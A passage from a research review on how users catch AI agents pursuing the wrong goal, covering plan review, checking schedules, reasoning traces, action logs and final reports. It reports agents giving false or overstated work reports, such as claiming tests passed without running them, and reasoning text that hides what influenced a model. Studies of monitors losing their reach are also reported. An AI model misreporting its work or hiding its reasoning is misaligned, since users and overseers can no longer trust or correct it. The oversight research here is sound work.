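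*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest measurement of how well people infer open-ended goals from software actions. Two language-processing specialists viewed recordings of 50 web sessions and 50 Android sessions, with each click and screen visible, and wrote down what they thought the person had been trying to do. Their descriptions matched the actual task in 80% of the web sessions and 76% of the Android sessions. To count as a match, any reasonable way of completing one description had to complete the other as well.

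Most of the remaining descriptions were only partly right, for instance because they were too general. One task was to turn on the WiFi, but it was already on, so the recording showed only someone looking at the settings. An observer can also identify the task but miss the motive. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing a flight, perhaps for its price or its departure time. If the cheapest flight also leaves at the best time, an agent that has the user's priority wrong will still choose the right flight, and the user will learn about the error only on a later trip.

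These results probably overstate how well users would infer an agent's goal. The specialists saw complete, successful sessions by human users and didn't have to reach a conclusion before the last step. There seem to be no experiments in which people watch a language-model agent and name its goal while it is still working.

Users may also not know how a competent agent would behave. The dot's detour around the gap was informative only to people who could see the gap. Someone who doesn't know that a change could be made in one file has no reason to be suspicious when a coding agent opens six. Persiani and Hellström therefore argue that an agent has to plan with the observer's beliefs about it in mind, even though those beliefs may be inaccurate. An ordinary user may learn very little from a plan that is clear to an engineer.

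*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design test situations, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

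When an agent often blunders, an odd action is weaker evidence of a wrong goal, because the agent might simply have clicked the wrong link. Frequent blunders correspond to a lower $\beta$ in the formula for choosing actions. If the alternatives are equally good under both goals, halving $\beta$ turns a tenfold difference in likelihood into roughly a threefold one. After the payment to the bakery, the user's belief that the agent has the wrong goal would then be 34% instead of 84%. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) notes that different failures can produce similar behaviour but need different remedies. Going back a page corrects a wrong click, but an agent whose goal is to buy a finished cake will then find another bakery.

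People can guess fairly safely what an animal wants, such as food, and then infer from its behaviour what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so the same behaviour has many more possible explanations. This problem seems less serious for a shopping agent, because the user's request narrows down what it could plausibly be trying to do.

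An agent's speed makes it harder to infer its goal in time to correct it. Baker and colleagues paused the animation whenever they wanted a judgment, and the dot left a trail so that participants didn't have to remember its path. An agent doesn't pause unless it was designed to. If the user has only one step in which to intervene, they might have a few seconds to see the bakery's website, realise what it implies and find the stop button.

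### Letting a language model do the inference

A second AI system could watch the actions and infer the goal on the user's behalf. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received a list of possible goals, about 14 on average, and some or all of the actions in a plan. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

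OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was correct on 47.3% of problems when given 10% of the actions, and on 78.5% when given all of them. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights are public, improved from 67.3% to 96.9%. However, at 10% it named about five goals at once, so a user would often have been left with several possibilities. GPT-4o stayed between 32% and 45% however many actions it was given. An older method, which counts landmarks (actions that any agent with a given goal must take), improved from 44.8% to 98.8%.

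These figures don't show how early a model could recognise a goal, because the 10% was a random selection from the whole plan and could include its last step. The problems also came with a fixed list of goals that always included the right one, whereas a system watching a shopping agent would have to generate possible goals, such as "fly to Japan", itself.

Another approach is to explain the agent's actions to the user. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated explanations of an agent's behaviour using only its observed states and actions. Participants who received the explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. However, a user can predict an agent's next action without noticing that its goal is wrong. For example, they might correctly predict that the agent will open another shop and still not know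 whether its goal is to buy anything there.

### When two goals call for the same actions

Sometimes the right goal and the wrong goal require the same actions until the last one. An agent whose goal is to find the cheapest eggs with delivery and an agent whose goal is to buy them might both open several shops, compare prices and put a carton in the basket to see the delivery charge. Only the second agent then places the order. Every earlier action is equally likely under both goals, so the user's belief about the goal stays at the prior until then, even with a better log or closer attention.

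In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced a measure of this problem called worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take on an optimal path before its actions reveal its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to agents that don't act optimally. In the egg example, the measure counts every step before the order. The order is also the first action the user may be unable to reverse, so the intervention window has length zero.

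Hiding some of an agent's actions can keep its goal ambiguous for longer. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps an agent can take before its visible actions reveal its goal. If a shopping agent asks a shop for a delivery slot but the product displays only "working on your request", the user misses a clue to the agent's goal. The paper proposes placing sensors where they will reveal the most. For an agent product, that would mean displaying the few actions that distinguish between likely misreadings, even if it leaves out many others.

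Keren and colleagues propose limiting which actions are available to the agent. If a shopping agent has no stored payment card, it has to ask for one before it can buy the eggs, and the request reveals its goal before it spends any money. This also slows down purchases the user does want. If the available actions can't be changed, the user needs either other evidence, such as reasoning text in which the agent mentions that it is about to order, or a way to undo the purchase, so that they can still correct the mistake afterward.

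## Agreeing on the plan beforehand and choosing when to check

An agent's actions may reveal its goal too late, so it helps if the user learns the goal before the agent acts. The agent can ask a clarifying question, such as whether the user wants ingredients for a cheesecake or a finished one. It can also write out a plan, which the user can edit or reject before work starts. Several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, do both in a feature called Plan Mode.

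Questions and plans expose different goal errors. An agent only asks a question if it notices that a request is ambiguous. Operator presumably interpreted the request as an instruction to buy the eggs, so it had nothing to ask. A plan that ended with "place the order" would have exposed the misreading, because a plan can show what the agent takes for granted. But a question is harder to skim. Someone might read past "remove duplicate photos" in a plan, but they would have to think about the choice if the agent asked which copy to keep.

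A misreading can go unnoticed if the wording is too general. "Clean up the desktop" could mean moving files into folders or deleting them.

### Whether agents ask, and whether they ask in time

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with some instructions removed, distinguishes several ways an agent can ask too little. It may start important work before asking, ask too few questions for the amount of missing information, or act on an assumption without checking it.

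Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. In 84 *LHAW* tasks, a simulated user supplied the missing information partway through, at set percentages of the number of actions the agent needed when it had full instructions. For comparison, they also ran the tasks with full instructions from the start and without ever supplying the missing information.

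The table shows the results when the missing information was the goal, meaning what the agent was supposed to deliver. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (short tasks with online tools) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
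| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |

On the short tool tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but learning it at 70% was useless. On the code repair tasks, learning the goal still helped a lot at 90%. The agents failed most of the office tasks whatever they were told, so those results provide little evidence about timing.

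The paper's abstract claims that goal clarification loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, and that clarification of any kind in the second half is worse than none. The tool tasks come close to supporting the claim about goals, but the code repair results contradict both claims. The samples are also small, and most of the figures for the tool tasks come from 18 combinations of task and model. It still seems sensible for agents to ask about goals early, particularly since these success rates don't count harm along the way. An agent that learns the right goal 90% of the way through the run may still deliver the right file, but only after sending emails it can't take back.

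Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often didn't guarantee better work. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%. Newer models may behave differently.

### What a plan adds to the questions

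People seem willing to answer an agent's questions. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a Plan Mode for a Microsoft Excel agent, and its users directly answered 88 of the 99 questions it asked. The planning agent could read the workbook but not change it. After asking its questions, it wrote a plan of at most seven steps, each one sentence long. Users could edit the plan, or have the agent carry out only the first few steps so that they could look at the result.

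Each of the 24 participants did two similar tasks with the same agent, one with Plan Mode and one without it. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. Kumar and colleagues recorded when participants first mentioned each thing they wanted.

| When a new requirement came up | With Plan Mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 46% | 64% |
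| In answer to a question | 37% | 1% |
| After reading the plan | 7% | – |
| After seeing changes to the workbook | 10% | 35% |

Participants gave far more input when answering the questions than when reviewing the plan. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and two edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. Participants preferred Plan Mode on almost every measure of creativity support and collaboration, but it mostly moved their conversation with the agent earlier, and their finished workbooks were much the same either way.

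These results don't show how well people spot a wrong plan. Kumar and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so the 14 people who left the plan alone may have had nothing to fix. The tasks also took only around 15 minutes, which left little time for a misunderstanding to become serious.

The 10% in the last row limits what any agreement beforehand can do, because some preferences only occur to people when they see them violated. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that users often left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, until they saw the agent doing something else. If the plan is only "add toothpaste to the basket", such a user has nothing to object to. Carrying out part of the plan and then stopping helps more, because the user can react to an actual basket or budget. Six of Kumar and colleagues' participants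 did this.

Software developers get more out of an agent's plan by questioning it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described drafting plans with agents and splitting up tasks to avoid later repairs, though they found it hard to state their goals precisely in ordinary language. One would ask the agent why the program needed two classes. Someone who can't program would struggle to ask that question or judge the answer.

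If an agent rewrites the whole plan after every comment, the user has to reread all of it or risk missing a change. Based on feedback from six participants in a preliminary study, *Plover* (2026), which presents a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, recommends clearer summaries of what changed and a way to edit one step without regenerating the rest. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) tests a similar idea with a prototype that lets users direct feedback at part of a plan.

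An agent may also abandon the plan once it starts work. Departures from an accepted plan or expected procedure were among the failures Reddit users reported most often. While building their prototype, Kumar and colleagues found that an agent doing both the planning and the work sometimes tried to edit the workbook during planning, or the plan during the work. So they split the job between two agents and gave the working agent no way to rewrite the plan. This keeps the agreed plan intact for comparison, but it doesn't make the agent follow it. The working agent also marks each step as done, so those marks are only its own account of its progress.

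### Plans that look right

The largest experiment on plan review covered here is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent was based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the results came out. The agent's initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

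Participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan or had to accept it, and whether they supervised each action or let the agent run alone. Those who supervised could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different one. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5.

| Group | Average plan quality | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan, agent ran alone | 3.8 | 54% |
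| Accepted the plan, supervised actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edited the plan, agent ran alone | 3.6 | 47% |
| Edited the plan, supervised actions | 3.7 | 56% |

Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse on average. Editing improved the flawed plan for the currency task but worsened all three correct plans. For the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who let the agent run alone. The overall differences in correct results between the four groups were not statistically significant.

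Users can trust a flawed plan, as many did in the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it would skip one. In the groups that couldn't edit the plan, the agent never completed this task correctly. Yet 89% of participants who let the agent run alone, and 80% of those who supervised it, said they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear structure made them look trustworthy. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

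This is weaker evidence about goal errors than it first appears, because the plan had the right goal. Its flaw was that it broke a formatting rule participants had learned in a tutorial, so someone could fully understand and agree with the plan and still miss the flaw. On another task, repaying a credit card, most participants trusted a plan that the researchers had rated as imperfect. Their trust was not unreasonable, since the agent running alone still got the right result 78% of the time.

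Even with a top-rated plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, nearly always because it filled in a detail wrongly or couldn't produce a valid action. Newer models presumably make fewer of these execution errors. The failures in the trip-planning task were closer to goal errors, because the agent often had a correct plan but chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who had accepted the plan, supervising the agent's actions raised the share of correct trips, but only from 6% to 23%.

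### Why users reject more plans than permission requests

There is one striking figure from actual use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post from August, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since people pay less attention to prompts that keep coming. But a rejection rate is not a detection rate. It depends on three things:

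$$\text{rejection rate} = w \times d + (1 - w) \times f$$

Here $w$ is the share of plans or requests that are wrong, $d$ is the share of wrong ones that users reject (the detection rate), and $f$ is the share of acceptable ones that users reject (the false alarm rate). Anthropic published only the left-hand side. Invented values of $w$, $d$ and $f$ show that very different users can produce the same result.

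| What users review | Actually wrong | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, careful users | 40% | 80% | 12% | 39% |
| Plans, users rejecting at random | 10% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Requests, careful users | 1% | 90% | 2% | 3% |
| Requests, users rejecting at random | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The published figures are consistent with every row. In an experiment from the same post, however, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which makes the third row unlikely. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for plans, in which researchers plant a wrong goal in a plan and count how many users reject it.

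People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to a goal error, such as preferring another method or getting a new idea while reading the plan. A plan covers the whole task, so people can find more to object to in it than in a request to run one routine command. Anthropic says that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which people should approve.

The comparison also changes if we count rejections per task. Suppose a task has one plan and 16 permission requests, and the user independently rejects each request 3% of the time. The chance of at least one rejected request is $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or about 39%, the same as for the plan.

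### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

Even with a good plan, users must decide when to check the agent's work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and playing a cooking game. In most tasks, participants checked only when the agent had finished. Seven of the eight disliked this, and one complained that the results were "so far off from what I originally intended".

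Participants usually went through the same four stages. They checked whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to do differently, and waited while it redid the work from that point. Of the 40 runs, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

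In five runs, participants failed to identify an error. In two of them, the agent had picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and it was unclear whether that was wrong. This difficulty is typical of goal errors, because whether a choice is wrong depends on what the user cares about. In the other three runs, all in the cooking game, participants could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. The agent had kept going after that mistake, and participants had expected it to correct itself.

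Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. If every step takes equally long to inspect and to redo, the expected remaining time is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\left[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\right]$$

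$P_{ij}$ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, $q_m$ is the probability that the first mistake is at step $m$, and $V$ is the expected time from a given step to the end if the remaining checks are in the best places. If all the steps are right, the user only spends time confirming, and the agent continues from $j$. If the first mistake is at step $m$, the user also inspects each step up to $m$, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo the rest. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from every step.

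The model lets reliability vary from step to step, so it can place checks close together where the agent is unreliable and further apart elsewhere. However, it assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that users always recognise a mistake when they check, and neither was true for the hotels.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking tasks. They did each kind of task once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. According to the model's settings, the agent got 87.5% to 93% of individual steps right, which implies that only about a third of whole runs would be free of mistakes.

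Checking along the way cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The extra checks helped most when the mistake came early, cutting the time by about 29%. They saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, because there was less to look through.

The large savings for early mistakes are encouraging, because an agent that misreads a request has often gone wrong from the start. But the planted mistakes were execution errors, such as taking a tomato instead of an onion or failing to replace an out-of-stock item. Six of each participant's seven runs also contained a mistake, and the product showed participants when to check. The experiment shows that well-placed checks save time for people who are looking for mistakes. Someone whose agent has worked perfectly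 for weeks may give each check much less thought.

### A simple checking interval

A simpler calculation shows what determines the best interval between checks. The numbers are invented for illustration and shouldn't be used as a recommendation for any product. Suppose a check takes $c$ seconds, each step takes $s$ seconds, the chance of an error at each step is $p$, and the user checks every $k$ steps.

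Spread over the steps, checking costs $c/k$ per step. The chance of an error in an interval is roughly $pk$ when $p$ is small. On average the error comes halfway through, so the agent wastes about $k/2$ steps, which take $sk/2$ seconds to redo. That adds $pk \times sk/2$ per interval, or $psk/2$ per step. The total cost per step is therefore about

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{psk}{2}$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

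$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{ps}}$$

If a check takes 20 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, it is best to check about every 14 steps. The best checking frequency is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs checking half as often.

So far this assumes that every check catches every error. Suppose instead that each check catches an existing error with probability $d$. It then takes $1/d$ checks on average to catch one, and the agent wastes $k(1/d - 1/2)$ steps instead of $k/2$. The best interval becomes

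$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c}{ps\,(1/d - 1/2)}}$$

If a check catches only a quarter of errors, this is about 5 steps. The time spent checking and redoing work also rises, from about 2.8 to about 7.5 seconds per step, so supervision takes up most of the time that a 10-second step could have saved.

The shorter interval makes sense only if a user who misses an error at one check has a fresh chance of catching it at the next. That may be true of a user who was briefly distracted, but it is less likely for a goal error, because a user who thinks the bakery's website is part of a search for flour may go on thinking so. In the extreme case, users catch a quarter of errors at the first check and never catch the rest. Extra checks then don't help with the missed errors, and the best interval is $\sqrt{2c/(psd)}$, or about 28 steps. So a low detection rate can be a reason to check more often or less often,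 depending on why users miss errors. If they misunderstand what they see, clearer information at each check would probably help more than another check.

A constant error rate also describes goal errors poorly. If the main risk is that the agent misread the request, most of that risk is present before the first step. Reviewing the plan and checking soon after the agent starts would then be more useful than evenly spaced checks.

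The calculation doesn't work for irreversible actions, because it treats every error as lost time. Suppose the agent pays for a non-refundable $500 ticket at its sixth step. With a 2% chance of an error at each of the first five steps, there is about a 10% chance that something has already gone wrong, so the expected loss from paying is about $50. A 20-second check just before the payment would be worthwhile for most people even if it caught only a quarter of errors. But a check only helps if it falls within the intervention window, and a user who checks every 14 steps would look eight steps after the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears to be.

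### When users step in on their own

A product could instead leave the timing to users, or try to predict when they would want to step in. Guo and colleagues collected 400 runs in which 20 people used a web agent that they could pause or take over from at any time. The researchers set half of the tasks, and the participants supplied the other half.

People stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce a preference, or to help with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus. Sometimes they stopped the agent in advance because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. Their supervision styles fell into four groups. The first hardly ever intervened. The second intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. The third intervened often and took turns with the agent, and the fourth made short, earlier corrections and handed control back. A safeguard that relies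 on users stepping in would give the first group very little protection.

The researchers trained language models to predict, before each action by the agent, whether the user would intervene. The best one was right on 85.3% of steps. But users intervened on only about 15% of the test steps, so a rule that always predicts "no intervention" is also right 85.3% of the time. A better measure is the F1 score for interventions, which is high only if a model predicts most of them with few false alarms. The best model scored 0.302 out of 1, compared with 0.257 for a rule that predicts an intervention at every step. The paper reports an improvement of 61.4–63.4% over untrained models, but those models did far worse than always predicting "no intervention".

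Guo and colleagues also built a version of the agent that asked for input only when their model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. The comparison wasn't randomised, and it measured how people felt about the agent, not how many errors they caught.

A deeper problem with using such predictions to catch goal errors is that the training data record when users stepped in, not when they should have. If a user didn't notice that the agent had chosen the wrong flight, the data label that step as needing no intervention. A model that learned this perfectly would pause the agent where an attentive user would have stopped it anyway, and let it continue where that user would have missed the error. It could still help people who had looked away, by calling them back when someone watching would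 have stepped in.

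## What reasoning traces, action logs and final reports reveal

When users check on an agent, they depend on records of its work. The model writes reasoning text before it acts, the product's software logs each action, and the model writes a final report when it finishes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to a day next week without meetings. The dentist's only free slot is on Thursday, when the user has a budget meeting. The agent moves the meeting to Friday, which notifies four colleagues, and then books the dentist's slot. The user wanted the agent to work around the meetings, so moving one is a goal error. The records of this invented run might look like this.

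| Record | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model, before acting | "The only slot is Thursday at 10, during the budget meeting. If I move the meeting to Friday, Thursday will have no meetings." |
| Action log | The product's software, during the run | Read calendar. Read dentist's booking page. Moved "Budget meeting" from Thursday to Friday and notified 4 people. Booked Thursday at 10. Cancelled old appointment. |
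| Final report | The model, after finishing | "Your dentist appointment is now on Thursday at 10. You have no meetings that day." |

A user can see the error in the reasoning text before the colleagues hear anything, and in the log once the agent has moved the meeting. Everything in the final report is true, but it doesn't show the error.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much such records preserve. They had agents investigate, fix, test and assess 37 programming problems. A language model then picked out facts from the full record of each run, such as failed attempts and remaining risks, and turned them into 4,799 usable questions. The same model answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the agent's messages to the user, 73.6% from everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record, which includes the reasoning text.

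The reader was a language model that read everything it was given, so these figures describe what a diligent reader could recover. Xu and colleagues kept only questions that the full record could at least partly answer, though this excluded very few. Most questions were about details of the work, not the agent's goal. But for the facts that two models picked out as important to a supervisor, the gap between the messages and the full record was still about 36 percentage points.

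More than half of the gap came from things the agents had mentioned in too little detail. In the dentist example, the agent might have reported "some calendar changes" without naming the meeting. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact to the agents' messages didn't measurably help the reader, but adding the supporting details did.

### Whether the reasoning text can be trusted

Reasoning text is most useful when the right and wrong goals lead to the same actions, as when an agent asked to compare egg prices is trying to buy eggs.

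However, the reasoning text can leave out what led to a decision. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, they often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, so they check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

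$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out this influence also tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of candor.

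Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and differed more by model family and training method than by size. Three ways of classifying whether the same texts acknowledged the hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

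The hint test may understate how much reasoning text reveals about an agent's plans. A hint can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without requiring it to work anything out. Rearranging a week of appointments takes more thought, and a model that has to do that thinking in writing is more likely to reveal its plan. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accordingly say that the first condition for useful monitoring is that the model needs the text for complex reasoning. They warn that the most advanced models can increasingly reason without it.

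Users need to be able to spot the problem, but they don't need a perfect account of the model's computation. Researchers call reasoning text monitorable if an observer can detect a particular behaviour from it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that showing text is faithful doesn't show it is monitorable, or vice versa. In the dentist example, the reasoning text could be entirely faithful and still not help a user who skims past the sentence about the budget meeting.

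The latest disclosures from developers suggest that some newer models are harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic had raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its past models, though still legible. These assessments rely mainly on private tests without a common method, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also mostly concern automated monitors looking for serious misbehaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether a customer would notice, for example, that an agent had moved a meeting.

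### Summaries of the reasoning

Many users never see the original reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, expose only summaries, and that Google's Vertex platform shows the raw text only in its own console. Anthropic has several display settings, and the paper describes one as returning the raw text to the program that called the model. These options are mostly for companies building on the models, and what an ordinary user sees also depends on what those companies choose to display.

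Records from actual use suggest that users often see very little of an agent's reasoning. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, 82.9% of them with Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any separate reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, slightly longer than "Checking the calendar for a free day", and they take this as a sign that the reasoning had been summarised. The recording program may have missed some of what was on the screen.

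A summary like that would be accurate for the dentist example but would still hide the error. Li and colleagues point out that summarising can remove a model's doubts and changes of mind and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they didn't measure how often this happens. Losing the doubts seems particularly bad for catching goal errors. If the agent wrote "the user may not want me to move this meeting", that would be the most useful sentence in the trace, but a summary of the agent's decisions could easily omit it.

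Developers have reasons to withhold the full reasoning trace. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could use it to train their own models and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They also warn that a model trained not to write certain things in its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Showing customers the full trace could make developers more tempted to train models this way, because they would want the trace to look presentable. With a separate summary, they can tidy up what customers see without training the model to change what it writes in its reasoning.

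### What the action log leaves open

The product's software records each action as it happens, so the action log, unlike the reasoning text and the final report, doesn't depend on the model to describe its own work. A goal error may appear in the log as an action unrelated to the task, such as a change to a meeting when the user asked only about a dentist appointment.

The log doesn't show why the agent did something, and often doesn't show what an action meant. If the entry in the dentist example were only "updated calendar event", the user might assume it referred to the appointment. A log can also show a real success that is unrelated to what the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sent a correction to a live service and then saw a result indicating that the service was healthy. The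 result was real, but it referred to the old version, and the new one hadn't started.

Missing actions are harder to notice than unwanted ones. In a session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent reported that all tests had passed. The log contained twelve actions, some of which searched the test files, but none ran the tests. To notice this, a user would have to know what a test run looks like in a log.

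In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed a ledger of actions as a lighter alternative to approval. They added that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. In the dentist example, a log lets the user move the meeting back, but by then four colleagues have received the notice and may have changed their plans. Shavit and colleagues also suggested showing the agent's reasoning next to its actions, which would explain an entry like "updated calendar event".

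Even a ledger can be long, since the median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. A log of only those actions would have about one entry for every five sessions. It would be easy to read, but it would miss goal errors made up of ordinary actions, such as moving a meeting.

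### What agents report about abandoned plans

The final report is the shortest record and probably the one users read most. It is also the easiest place for the agent to tell the user that it changed its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether agents report what they did or what they had said they would do.

For each session, the researchers compared the agent's stated plans, its action log and its final message. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims in the final message. When the researchers checked 50 passages by hand, they found that about 81% of the extracted plan steps were actually in the text.

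Final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since the median report contained four claims. More worryingly, users could learn almost nothing from a report's omissions about whether something had gone wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. To see how the reports dealt with this, the researchers sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated what they call a repair index:

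$$\text{repair} = \frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

$R$, $P$ and $L$ are the sequences of steps in the report, the plan and the log, and $|R|$ is the number of steps in the report. $LCS$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

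Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

The index was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three sequences, and its median was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work done. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (ρ = 0.55), and when they had departed furthest, their reports tended to be closer to the abandoned plan than to their work.

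Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can't be positive. The negative values among agents that kept to their plans are therefore weak evidence that those agents reported well. The positive values among agents that strayed far from their plans are more informative, since the definitions don't guarantee them. The relationship also held when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences.

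The study doesn't show how often reports omit or misstate a change of plan. A positive index doesn't mean that anything in the report is false, and the six types of step are too broad to reveal many goal errors. For example, moving the budget meeting and booking the dentist would probably both count as writing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a language model to count unsupported claims, but they drew no conclusions from its count because it was too lenient. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who checked them against the log accepted 36%.

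Yang and colleagues measured false reporting more directly, though they did not look specifically at claims about plans. They checked 435 work reports from the same public collection of sessions by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They separately analysed 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved.

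In one of these cases, a user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card in an app. The agent edited a list on the settings page instead and reported that the message would now appear on the card. The user could find the mistake by opening the app, but the report would make checking seem unnecessary.

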